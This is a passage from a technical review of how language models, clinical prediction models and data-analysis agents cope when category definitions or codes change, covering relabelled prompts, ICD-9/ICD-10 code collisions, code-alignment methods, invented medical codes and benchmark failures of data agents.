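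Outdated examples can be worse than none. With the definitions of "protest" and "rally" exchanged and no examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 0.349 against the new definitions. When the researchers added examples with the old labels, the score dropped to 0.221. An institution that revises a definition but leaves its old examples in an agent's prompt could see a similar drop. After the Consortium decided to stop recording strikes, for instance, someone would need to remove the strikes from any stored examples as well as from the codebook.

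Relabelling the examples to match the definitions raised scores, even when every definition had moved to another name. In that case, Mistral-7B's score rose from about 0.02 with the old examples to between 0.485 and 0.704 with the new ones. Small models can therefore use familiar words in unfamiliar senses. They may not be reading the definitions, though, because copying the labels of similar examples would produce much of the same improvement.

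Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot flip their labels at all, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so no model could score above zero. In a more informative result, about half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on film reviews followed the reversed labels after eight examples with "positive" and "negative" swapped. Krishna Kumar sampled the examples from the dataset rather than choosing those most similar to the review being classified, which may have made them easier to disregard.

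### Changing to a rival definition

Institutions more often draw the boundary of a familiar concept in different places than call a threat "aid", which is rare. Mamaev and colleagues measured how models respond to these differences by having Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 label the same texts under each rival definition of a concept. They used 25 published definitions of six concepts, and the models could include a text, exclude it or call it indeterminate.

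For any two prompts *d* and *d*′, the researchers calculated the share of texts that received different labels:

δ(*d*, *d*′) = texts with different labels under *d* and *d*′ ÷ texts labelled under both

Definition sensitivity is the average of δ over all pairs of rival definitions of a concept. But a change in wording alone can also change a model's answers. The researchers therefore paraphrased some definitions without altering their requirements and averaged δ over pairs of wordings of the same definition. They call this average the paraphrase floor. If definition sensitivity is no higher than the floor, the rules in the definitions have had no visible effect.

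In this table, the first figure in each cell is definition sensitivity and the second is the paraphrase floor, both in percent.

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
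| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Definition sensitivity ranged from 2.9% to 61.0%, and the floor from 1.4% to 22.2%. In every cell, sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor.

The highest figure, Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news, is misleading. The texts were single-sentence claims without the facts about the publisher that some definitions require. Sonnet tended to give all 600 texts the same label under a given definition. It excluded them all under one definition and called almost all of them indeterminate under two others. Two prompts could therefore disagree on nearly every text or on none, regardless of what the texts said.

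For the fourth definition, Sonnet received the texts in twelve batches of 50. It labelled every text in four batches indeterminate and excluded every text in the other eight. When the researchers reran one of the four with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. With both paraphrases of this definition, Sonnet excluded every text. The original wording therefore disagreed with each paraphrase on a third of the texts, while the two paraphrases produced identical labels. The 22.2% floor is the average of these three disagreement rates. Without Sonnet's fake-news results, sensitivity ranges from 2.9% to 53.7% and the floor from 1.4% to 15.2%.

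A changed label does not by itself show that the model applied the new rule correctly, and Mamaev and colleagues had no human labels to check against. But some changes had a predictable direction, because the Consortium's 2024 definition is stricter than its 2021 one, so texts should move out of the protest category and hardly ever into it. The changes were more one-sided than random changes would be, with 264 texts moving out and 10 moving in for Gemma, and 309 moving out and 14 moving in for Sonnet.

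In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, rival definitions of toxic language and used data with human labels. The share of texts the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with narrow definitions and about 9 to 13 points too high with broad ones, so the models clearly responded to the definition's scope. Their average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether or not the definition fit the data. An agent therefore can't rely on a model's stated confidence to detect that it has the wrong codebook.

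Definitions, examples and other additions to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes that models made when given the category's name alone, and 20.8% of the mistakes made with more than 90% confidence. Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain the concept in its own words. Models tended to be more accurate on a dataset when their explanation was closer to that dataset's definition. The correlation was moderate, at 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets, but it suggests that a definition works best when it is close to how the model already interpreted the word.

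### Why the results differ

A rearranged codebook is a harder and less natural test than a rival definition. To pass it, a model has to write "aid" when it reads about a threat. With a rival definition, the model only has to label some borderline cases differently. An agent that converts Consortium data to CAMEO's terms has to do the same, so the experiments with rival definitions are the better guide to how it is likely to behave.

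The studies also measure different things. Mishra and colleagues count answers that match a particular definition, while Mamaev and colleagues count answers that change. The same model can do badly on the first measure and show a large effect on the second. On the Pakistani data, only about a fifth of Mistral-7B's answers matched the original pairing of labels and definitions after the definitions were moved between labels, so the new codebook had evidently affected many of them. Most were labels that neither the old nor the new pairing supported.

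Size probably matters too, but these experiments can't show how much. Most of the models that failed with rearranged codebooks had 7 to 9 billion parameters, while the two open models in the study by Mamaev and colleagues had 27 and 31 billion. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama also favoured the original pairing, and the nine models that responded to rival definitions of toxicity included some of the small ones. None of the studies gave the same model both kinds of test. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models would pass the elephant test or follow a rearranged codebook.

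A larger gap is that all these experiments ask the model to read a text and assign a label, whereas an agent often has only the label. It sees "type 2" in a table and has to work out from the codebook, without the original news report, which events the code could cover. The results with neutral placeholders are mildly encouraging, since a bare number has no everyday meaning to compete with the definition. But the models in that test were choosing placeholders, not interpreting codes someone else had entered. A closer test would give an agent a table in which "protest" includes rallies in support of a politician, along with the codebook that explains this, and ask for a count under CAMEO's definitions.

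## What happens to a trained predictor when the codes change

A predictor with a fixed list of codes learns about them only from its training records, so its predictions can be accurate only to the extent that the new coding matches the old.

### From code to prediction

Suppose a patient's record contains the code V22, and a hospital wants to predict whether the patient will die during the stay. The program looks for V22 in its list and finds it at, say, position 412. It then takes row 412 from its table of learned numbers. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AutoMap*, write these steps in roughly this form:

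e = Eᵀc, and then ŷ = F(e₁, e₂, …)

Here c is a column of zeros with a single 1 at the code's position, E is the table, and e is the row the multiplication picks out. The function F, usually a neural network, combines the rows for all the codes from the patient's visits into a prediction ŷ.

The program uses the string "V22" only to find the row, so if it finds the wrong one, nothing later in the calculation can reveal the mistake.

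### How the lookup goes wrong

A code may be missing from the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary of CLMBR, a model trained on Stanford's hospital records, contains the 65,536 codes that were most frequent there. According to *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), CLMBR drops every other code. A patient with a dropped diagnosis then looks the same to the model as a patient who never had it. Codes for rare diseases and new codes are the most likely to be dropped. For example, a model trained before 2020 has no entry for COVID-19.

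A new code may also match a row that the predictor learned for a different meaning. ICD-9 codes are mostly numbers, but some begin with E or V, as *Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes, while every ICD-10 code begins with a letter. ICD-9 uses V01 to V82 for factors that influence a person's health status, such as pregnancy or a past illness, while ICD-10 uses V codes for transport accidents. V22.2 is valid in both. In ICD-9 it means that a patient is pregnant but came in for another reason, and in ICD-10 it means that a motorcycle rider was hurt away from public roads in a collision with another two- or three-wheeled motor vehicle. A predictor trained on ICD-9 would use the row it learned from pregnant women, few of whom die in hospital, and would probably underestimate the rider's risk of death.

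The American edition of ICD-10 adds more characters to V22.2, so the full codes differ. But developers often shorten codes to keep the list manageable, and V22 is then the same string in both revisions. Leaving out the dot creates other collisions. For example, E8809 is a fall on stairs in the American ICD-9 (E880.9) and a disorder of blood proteins in the American ICD-10 (E88.09). Storing the scheme's name with each code prevents these collisions. A code from a revision the predictor wasn't trained on is then treated as unknown, and a program can at least count unknown codes.

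The third problem is a code that keeps its meaning but becomes more or less common. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from intensive-care records at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where item 6702, the code for mean arterial blood pressure, suddenly became more frequent in 2004. For each measurement, the paper's models received the value, whether staff had taken it in that hour, and the time since the last one. More frequent measurement changes the last two inputs even if patients' blood pressure stays the same.

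In a hypothetical example, 100 patients in the training records have a certain diagnosis code and 20 of them die, so the model learns to associate the code with a 20% risk of death. Coders then start using the code for milder disease too, which adds another 100 patients, two of whom die. The risk among patients with the code is now 11%, but the model still associates it with 20%. Feldman, Faust and colleagues warn in *Beyond Volume* (2017) that analysts can mistake such shifts for clinical changes. They add that one chronic illness, labelled differently over the years, can look like three illnesses.

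### Losses when record systems and hospitals change

The early studies used a change of software at a single hospital. Beth Israel replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008, and the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Nestor and colleagues trained four types of model to predict deaths in intensive care. They tested the models on each year from 2003, retraining them each time on all earlier years. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

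When the models used the raw item numbers, their scores fell sharply in 2008. The largest drop from the first test year was between 0.13 and 0.29, depending on the model. Clinical experts then sorted the 181 items into 68 groups, which put the old and new item numbers for heart rate in the same group. This reduced the largest drop to between 0.01 and 0.13. The random forest, which had been the worst affected model with the raw item numbers, saw its largest drop shrink from 0.29 to 0.06.

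The hospital was the same before and after the switch, so most of the difference probably came from coding. Some of it may have had another cause, because the experts also merged items that had never changed, such as glucose from a finger stick and glucose from a blood sample. With yearly retraining, only one of the four models began to recover, and that took about two years of new data.

Gong and colleagues studied the same switch in 2017, automatically linking item names to shared concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies. MIT CSAIL's *Predicting Adverse Events Across Changing Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that adding these concepts predicted deaths and long stays better than using the system's own codes alone. In later tests by Nestor and colleagues, this kind of automatic grouping helped some models, but less than the experts' groups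 did.

*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained at a children's hospital in Toronto and applied to adults at Beth Israel. The researchers had converted both hospitals' records to the same standard vocabulary, yet 69.8% of the events at Beth Israel had no row in the Toronto table. Over 13 prediction tasks, the best transferred model had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model trained at Beth Israel. The PORTER study, by much the same team, found a wider gap over 36 tasks. Its fixed-list model dropped 69% of events and scored 0.810, compared with 0.848 for a local model.

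These losses look small for models that ignored more than two-thirds of the events. One reason is that the researchers retrained the last step, a simple classifier, on Beth Israel patients. A hospital that installed a finished predictor without retraining that step could see much larger losses. The share of unknown events also overstates how different the records were. Each row stood for a concept together with a range of values, so a familiar blood test with an unfamiliar result could count as unknown.

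### Codes, patients and care

The Toronto and Boston hospitals differ in much more than their codes. One treats children and the other adults, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer test cannot separate the effect of vocabulary from the effects of patients and institutions.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) point out in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that when definitions differ between sites, a model appears to face a new population, although it is really seeing "different variables with the same name". Other differences between sites are real, such as differences in the causes of disease and in which tests clinicians order and when. Lasko and colleagues suspected that these real differences caused many failures, but knew of no experiment that had compared the size of the two effects.

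In the PORTER study, Guo and colleagues kept the Toronto patients, their histories and their outcomes the same, and changed only the names of the events, from the standard vocabulary to the hospital's own. The two sets of names had only two descriptions in common. A fixed-list model could not run on the renamed records. PORTER, which reads descriptions instead of codes, could run on them, but its score fell from 0.884 to 0.848. A fixed-list model trained from scratch on the hospital's own terms scored 0.873, so the unfamiliar names account for about 0.025 of PORTER's drop.

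A predictor can still lose accuracy at a new institution when the variables match. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a blood pressure model trained at Beth Israel on patients from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. One version used only variables that both databases defined identically, yet its R² fell from 0.214 to −0.115, which is worse than predicting the average blood pressure for everyone. A conversion table could not have prevented this failure because the definitions already matched, though the test had only 1,060 cases.

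### Aligning two sets of codes without a table

Someone usually has to link the old codes to the new ones by hand, or find an official table. AutoMap is designed to work without either. It relies on codes having similar patterns of co-occurrence across hospitals. A code for diabetes, for example, tends to occur with codes for kidney disease, whatever strings a hospital uses. If two hospitals treat similar patients, their tables of vectors should have roughly the same shape, and a rotation should align them.

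AutoMap looks for that rotation in four steps:

1. It learns vectors for the new hospital's codes from its records, so that codes which occur together get similar vectors.
2. It groups the codes by the upper levels of each scheme's hierarchy and calculates how similar each group is to every other group in its own scheme. Sorted by size, these similarities form a fingerprint that doesn't depend on names. Groups with similar fingerprints become provisional matches.
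3. It finds the matrix W that best rotates the matched new vectors onto the old ones. The solution is W = UVᵀ, where U and V come from a singular value decomposition of the matched vectors. The program uses W to improve the matches, recalculates W, and moves down to finer groups.
4. It adjusts W further with two training signals. One comes from a second network that tries to tell the rotated vectors from the original ones, and the other from prediction errors on labelled patients.

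The predictor itself stays as it was. It receives the rotated vectors in place of the ones it learned.

In the hardest test, Wu and colleagues trained a predictor on ICD-9 diagnosis codes from MIMIC-III, a database of Beth Israel's intensive-care patients, and then gave it only drug codes. Every method except the fully labelled model had outcomes for only 100 patients with drug codes. The score for deaths is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model identifies more of the deaths with fewer false alarms. Its maximum is 1.

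| Method | How it handles the drug codes | Deaths | Length of stay (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully labelled | Trains on drug codes with all the outcomes | 0.715 | 0.306 |
| AutoMap | Aligns groups of codes, then single codes | 0.590 | 0.302 |
| Transfer learning | Fits a new table to the old model | 0.564 | 0.300 |
| MUSE | Aligns single codes with a competing network | 0.491 | 0.302 |
| Direct training | Trains a new model on the 100 patients | 0.470 | 0.316 |
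| VecMap | Aligns single codes by their similarities | 0.355 | 0.301 |

In predicting deaths, AutoMap closed about half the gap between direct training and the fully labelled model. Its lead over transfer learning was only 0.026, about one standard deviation of either score, although Wu and colleagues report it as statistically significant. The length-of-stay results are weak evidence about the methods, because even direct training on 100 patients scored above the supposed upper limit.

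A model can predict well without translating codes correctly. It may place insulin near diabetes because both carry similar information about a patient's risk, but insulin is not a diagnosis, and an agent that counted insulin codes as cases of diabetes would be misreading them. Even between ICD-9 and ICD-10, where correct matches exist, AutoMap included the right code among its ten nearest candidates only 67% of the time.

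AutoMap also performed worse with new hospitals than with new codes. When Wu and colleagues moved the same type of predictor between ICD-9 and ICD-10 within eICU, AutoMap scored 0.271 for predicting deaths and the fully labelled model scored 0.265. When the predictor also moved from hospitals in the Midwest to hospitals in the South, AutoMap scored 0.199 and the fully labelled model scored 0.258. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different patients, but it fits the blood pressure result.

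### Replacing codes with their descriptions

PORTER avoids the fixed list by giving each event a short description, such as "Measurement:" followed by the name of the test. A text encoder then converts the description into a vector, which is used as the event's row. A code that was not in the predictor's training data gets a vector near those of similarly worded events, without retraining or a table.

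To test whether the wording mattered, Guo and colleagues replaced the encoder's vector for each description with a different random one. The average AUROC fell only from 0.884 to 0.879 on the original Toronto records, but from 0.848 to 0.780 on the renamed ones. Evidently, information about what the codes mean adds little to a predictor's accuracy until the codes change. At Beth Israel, PORTER scored 0.823, which closed about a third of the gap between the fixed-list model and the local one.

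PORTER also handles some differences in measurement units. When the hospital gives a normal range for a test, PORTER expresses the result as a position within that range, with 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper. A glucose result then gets the same number in either of the usual units. When no range is available, PORTER uses the size of the raw number, so the unit matters again.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on label names language models have already seen. Categories with the same description get the same vector, even if their coding rules differ. ICD-9's code for uremia covers all ages and ICD-10's N19 excludes newborns, but their descriptions are similar. A fixed-list model trained on ICD-9 would drop N19, and someone could notice the gap, whereas a text-based model processes the code without any sign of trouble.

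*MedRep* (Kim and Lee, 2025) adds a short definition and information from a medical ontology to each concept, and reports that predictors then keep more of their performance on outside data. But a language model writes the definitions, so they give the general meaning of a term rather than one hospital's rules for using it. Matching concepts by meaning can also erase distinctions. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026), which transfers a predictor from Taiwanese insurance records to American hospital records, notes that several American concepts may be mapped to the same Taiwanese one.

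### Switching the codes a model assigns

Laya-IsoToken, published in November 2026, uses descriptions to assign codes to discharge summaries rather than to interpret codes already in a record.

Most coding models keep a separate set of trained weights for every code, so a hospital that changes schemes needs thousands of summaries labelled under the new one. In *Laya-IsoToken*, Wang (2026) instead trained a model on ICD-9 summaries to match short passages with code descriptions, keeping the descriptions' vectors fixed during training. To switch schemes, the program calculates vectors for the new descriptions and applies several corrections, including one that prevents closely related codes from all being matched to the same phrase. Preparing 26,085 ICD-10 codes took 0.32 seconds and required no labelled ICD-10 summaries.

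Wang measured the results by micro-F1, which pools all the assigned codes and penalizes both wrong and missed ones. On ICD-9, Laya-IsoToken scored 62.6%, matching the best published model trained the usual way. On ICD-10 it scored 32.2%. With the same correction for competing codes, an ICD-9 model whose output Wang converted using the official American mappings reached 28.7%. A model trained on 89,000 ICD-10 summaries had scored 58.5%, though only on frequent codes. The official mappings did better on surgical procedures, scoring 8.3% to Laya-IsoToken's 3.1%.

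When a language model, Gemma-4-31B, checked Laya-IsoToken's suggestions against 1,000 full summaries, the score rose from 32.4% to 40.6%. Working alone, Gemma scored 30.9%, and 16.0% of the codes it produced did not exist. Hospitals that have some labelled ICD-10 summaries can also add their old ICD-9 ones to the training data. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) found that this raised micro-F1 on about 18,000 rare codes by 27% compared with training on ICD-10 alone.

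An agent could use such a system to recode old cases under a new scheme, but only if it had the summaries as well as the codes, and at these scores the resulting counts would be unreliable. The system may be more useful for giving some warning of where errors will be common. Before processing any ICD-10 summary, Laya-IsoToken calculates how far each new code's description lies from what the ICD-9 descriptions cover. The average F1 per code was 14.3% for the closest quarter of codes and 4.2% for the most distant quarter. This distance would not reveal a new coding rule under a familiar name, because the new description would lie close to the old one.

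## Where a misread category enters an agent's work and how it spreads

An agent can misread a code at several points between the user's request and the final action. In an invented example, a trade ministry asks an agent to invite every exporter among 10,000 registered firms to apply for a grant. Under the grant's rules, an exporter is a firm that earned at least a tenth of last year's revenue abroad, from goods or services. The agent finds a customs register in which code 4 is labelled "exporter". Customs gives this label to any firm that has shipped goods abroad in the past five years.

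At each step, the agent could find out something about the register's scheme, but part of that information usually goes no further.

| Step | What the agent could consult | What usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a source | The catalogue entry | The register's purpose, which is customs control |
| Reading column names | The column description and codebook | The definition, once the agent has settled on a meaning |
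| Filtering on a value | The full list of codes and the coding rules | The firms that the filter removes |
| Joining tables | The codebooks of both tables | Which scheme each column came from |
| Summarising | The query and its log | The condition: "firms with code 4" becomes "exporters" |
| Handing over | Whatever the first agent passes on | Everything except the list and its heading |
| Acting | The grant's rules | The reason each firm is on the list |

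### Choosing a source and a column

Agents often choose the wrong source before they interpret any codes. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) gave agents 815 requests and catalogues of 11 to 166 databases. The best agent picked exactly the right set of databases for 60.55% of the requests. In 105 of the 815 requests, the right choice depended on what the user meant. Asking one clarifying question raised accuracy on these from 18–20% to 58–61%, depending on the model. A simulated user supplied the answers from two prepared interpretations, so real users might help less. The ministry's agent could ask what counts as an exporter, but only if it suspected that the word had more than one meaning.

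An agent may also be unsure which column a user's question refers to. In an example from *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a hospital database how many emergency patients there are. The question could refer to patients whose admission type is "urgent" or to those who came in through the emergency room. Even a codebook that defined both columns perfectly might not settle which group the user meant.

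An agent may also skip the documentation and rely on what it remembers about the database. Lee and colleagues found that leading models had often memorised the layout of two widely used hospital databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and could write queries without exploring them, so they renamed every table and column before their tests. An agent that works from memory could apply the public version's meanings to a hospital's own copy, even if the hospital has since changed them.

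An agent can keep to a wrong first guess despite contrary evidence. Agents in the Data Agent Benchmark often wrote a plan at the start and followed it even after the data had contradicted it, according to *Evals for Data Agents*, a summary of a talk by Shreya Shankar, one of the benchmark's creators.

### A filter on the wrong definition

The ministry's agent filters the register on code 4 and gets 800 firms. Of these, 560 meet the grant's definition, while the other 240 have shipped goods abroad but earned too little from exports last year. The filter also misses 140 firms that qualify, because they sell software or advice, which does not pass through customs.

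| | Meets the grant's definition | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 4 | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Other codes | 140 | 9,060 | 9,200 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of the selected firms that qualify, and recall is the share of qualifying firms that the filter selected:

precision = 560 ÷ 800 = 70%

recall = 560 ÷ (560 + 140) = 80%

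The total understates the error. The agent reports 800 exporters when there are 700, which is 14% too many, but it has misclassified 380 firms: it wrongly included 240 and missed 140. If the filter had missed 240 firms instead of 140, the total would have been correct.

A larger register would not help. With a million firms in the same proportions, the filter would select 80,000, of which 56,000 would qualify, and precision and recall would stay the same. More data reduce only the random error in an estimate. If the 10,000 firms were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with code 4 would run from about 7.5% to 8.5%, and with a million firms it would narrow to 7.95% to 8.05%. The share that meets the grant's definition is 7%, which is outside both intervals because they estimate the share with code 4.

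Repeating the analysis may not reveal the problem either, because every run can make the same mistake. Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse published data on eye patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. When the agent had only brief definitions of the outcomes, all six runs in two of its three modes selected 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because each used a strict inequality that left out cases exactly on the boundary. With a detailed analysis plan, seven of the eight runs that finished selected the right number.

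Suppose the agent then passes its 800 firms to a second agent in a file headed "Exporters". Every firm in the file has the same label, so the second agent can't use the label to separate the 560 from the 240. It would need another column, such as foreign revenue, and the grant's definition. Even then, it could not recover the 140 firms missing from the file.

Errors can also multiply. If the second agent narrows the list to "manufacturers" using another misread code that also has 70% precision, and the two errors are unrelated, only 49% of the remaining firms will meet both definitions.

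### Codes written from memory

An agent writing a filter needs to know which column to search and which code to match, and it may supply the code from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this by asking GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a detailed medical vocabulary, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries.

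When the models had no search tool, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the current American edition. Most of the invented codes ended in the wrong check digit, a final digit calculated from the others, so a short program could reject them. Other mistakes would pass that check. Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes were real but retired, and some came from extensions maintained by other organisations, such as Britain's National Health Service or the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente.

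GPT-5.2 sometimes used a different scheme, LOINC, which covers laboratory tests and other observations. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes gave a correct LOINC code and sometimes one for the largest dimension of a tumour.

When an agent filters patient records by a wrong code, the result would depend on the kind of mistake. An invented code matches no records, and the agent may notice the empty result. A retired code may match only older records, so a count over time would appear to fall when the code was withdrawn. A real code for another condition returns a plausible set of records for the wrong patients.

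That last kind may be the most common. When Born and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 exactly which phrases to code, 45.3% of its codes matched the answer key, 13.6% did not exist, and the remaining 41% existed but differed from the key. Some of the differing codes may have been acceptable alternatives, especially since much of the key came from the researchers' own commercial software. They acknowledge that this key favours their system in the accuracy scores, but it does not affect the count of nonexistent codes.

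Retrieval nearly eliminated the invented codes. A search returned the five SNOMED CT concepts whose names were closest to each phrase, and the model chose among them. GPT-5.2 then invented no codes, and each Claude model invented one. Retired codes fell below 1%. But Opus's F1, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 61.2% to 22.6%. Looking up a code ensures that it exists, but the code may still not mean what the agent needs. The strongest models of late 2026, which were not among the three tested, may invent fewer codes.

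### Joining, summarising and handing over

A join on category codes, unlike one on mismatched identifiers, can match every row and still be wrong if the two tables use the same code for different things. The combined table may not show that its columns came from different schemes.

Summaries can repeat such errors faithfully. In the eye study, the agent's reports nearly always agreed with its logs. In several runs, the agent measured the effect of initial eyesight per letter on the eye chart instead of per five letters, the usual unit. It correctly reported a hazard ratio (a measure of how strongly a factor changes the rate of an outcome) of 1.075. The equivalent for five letters is 1.075⁵, or about 1.44, so a doctor who assumed the usual unit would greatly underestimate the effect.

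In another run, a programming error reversed the relationship between initial eyesight and how long good vision lasted. The agent called the result paradoxical and drew a confident clinical conclusion from it. Wu, Fu and colleagues assessed 17 narrative summaries and found eight satisfactory on every criterion.

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to lose a category's definition. Many agents replace the record of their earlier steps with a summary as they work, or divide the work among several agents. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured the effects of both practices. Dividing the work lowered the main score by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Summarizing the record raised the score by 1.5 points for Opus but lowered it by 8.1 for Astra. The scores cover all kinds of error, so they show that either practice can lower performance, but not how often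 a definition gets lost.

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors spread when agents build a chain of tables, each calculated from earlier ones. GPT-5 scored 61.98 out of 100 when every step received correct inputs. Its score fell to 30.79 when a step earned credit only if every table it depended on was correct. Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule, which penalises a step even if the earlier error would not have changed its result. But in a separate count of calculation errors for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, errors inherited from earlier steps were about three times as common as errors made in the step itself.

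When the ministry's agent sends its invitations, some of the 240 unqualified firms will apply and be rejected, and many rejections might alert the ministry. But the 140 missing firms will hear nothing, so they will have no reason to complain. Officials learned of SAVE's errors partly because the citizens it had flagged could send in proof.

### Scores and failures on benchmarks

The hospital benchmark by Lee and colleagues tests agents in conversation. It has 366 tasks, and a simulated user begins each one with a vague question. The user might ask about Lopressor when the database lists the drug as metoprolol tartrate. The agent can ask for details, search the tables, columns and stored values, look things up online and run queries. Each agent tried every task five times.

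The best model overall, OpenAI's o4-mini, succeeded in 81.3% of attempts when the user only added conditions to a question, but in 35.8% when the user changed the goal in response to what the agent found. It succeeded in all five attempts on 57.7% of the first kind of task and 7.5% of the second. Much stronger models have appeared since.

The researchers then read failed conversations from o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among tasks that an agent failed every time, 51.9% of failures came from not finding all the relevant values in the database. Another 25.9% came from faulty queries, 14.8% from gaps in clinical knowledge and 7.4% from ignoring instructions. These percentages match 14, 7, 4 and 2 cases out of 27, so the sample may have been small.

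When an agent failed a task only sometimes, faulty queries caused 75% of the failures and incomplete searches for values only 15%. In one example, a user asked about patients with diabetes and then asked how many were over 65. After a slight change in the user's wording, the agent counted all patients over 65 instead of only those with diabetes. Such errors vary with the conversation, whereas an agent that doesn't connect "Coumadin" with warfarin is likely to make the same mistake each time.

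The Data Agent Benchmark, by Ma and colleagues, uses messier data. The researchers took open data, changed the format of identifiers, buried some values in free text and spread the tables across different database systems. The benchmark's 104 questions cover 17 datasets, and each requires at least two databases. The best of the three agents tested, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

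GPT-5 classified 57% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer as involving faulty implementation, 31% as involving a faulty plan and 11% as involving the wrong data. A second model put the shares at 44%, 42% and 13%, and a human reviewer agreed exactly with GPT-5 on 20 of 30 cases. The order of the categories is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Extra documentation made little difference. Removing both the database descriptions and the hints about altered data lowered accuracy by only two to five points. One agent abandoned a correct answer because a hint that applied to other questions made it suspect the identifiers. But most of this material described layouts and formats rather than category boundaries, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a good codebook.

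Later scores are higher. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) reports 94.67% on an earlier, 54-question version of the benchmark, where the reference agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.51%. Before receiving any questions, the paper's system learns which columns play the same role, such as `buyer_id` in one department's records and `customer_id` in another's. The best accuracy was lower, at 66.34%, on *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks also include long documents and multimedia. Changing only the software that runs the model shifted scores there by up to 15.36 points.

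### When the answer key is wrong

An ambiguous column description can make a benchmark's answer key unreliable. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of ELT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents load data from several sources and build new tables from it. The audit covered 81 tasks in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced tables that did not match the key, with 660 mismatched columns in total. For each column, Claude Opus 4.5 looked for a query that would reproduce the key, and a data engineer reviewed all of its reports.

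The audit attributed 33.0% of the mismatched columns to the benchmark rather than the agent. Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7%) contained at least one such column. One column was for the number of matches a football team had won in "the 2010 season". European seasons span two calendar years, and the description fit both 2009/10, which the agent chose, and 2010/11, which the answer key used.

In another case, the agent correctly gave the growth rate of Aruba's gross national product as 0.0441, but the answer key had it as a percentage, 4.41. The scoring program marked all 178 values in the column wrong. A third column was supposed to identify posts by "the most influential user", but the key matched only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th, and excluded users with scores above 87,000.

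The last case was one of 30 columns whose key no reasonable query could reproduce. Three engineers independently wrote queries for these columns, and on average two engineers' results agreed for only 57.8% of them. After Zanoli and colleagues removed the columns and corrected the scoring program, the same agent's score rose from 22.66% to 32.51% of the 203 tables.

They kept 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions, including the one about the 2010 season, because agents should be able to handle unclear requirements. That is reasonable if the agent can ask what the user meant or state its assumption. If it can only fill in the column, its score depends partly on whether it happens to guess the intended meaning.

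### How much of this is misreading

None of these studies counts misreadings separately. Their failure categories contain them in different proportions.

| Study and category | Share | Possible misreading | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, finding values | 51.9% of consistent failures | Coumadin patients counted as not taking warfarin | Spelling variants and abbreviations |
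| Ma and colleagues, implementation | 57% of wrong answers | "FEMALE" read as male because it contains "MALE" | Dates that a program fails to extract |
| Ma and colleagues, plan | 31% of wrong answers | A measure calculated under another definition | Averaging averages |
| Ma and colleagues, data selection | 11% of wrong answers | A similar column with another meaning | Looking in the wrong text field |
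| Zanoli and colleagues, domain knowledge | 2.4% of mismatched columns | "Winnings" read as race victories instead of points | Other gaps in specialist knowledge |
| Zanoli and colleagues, ambiguous description | 4.8% of mismatched columns | None, because the receiving category has no clear rules | Undefined seasons and totals |

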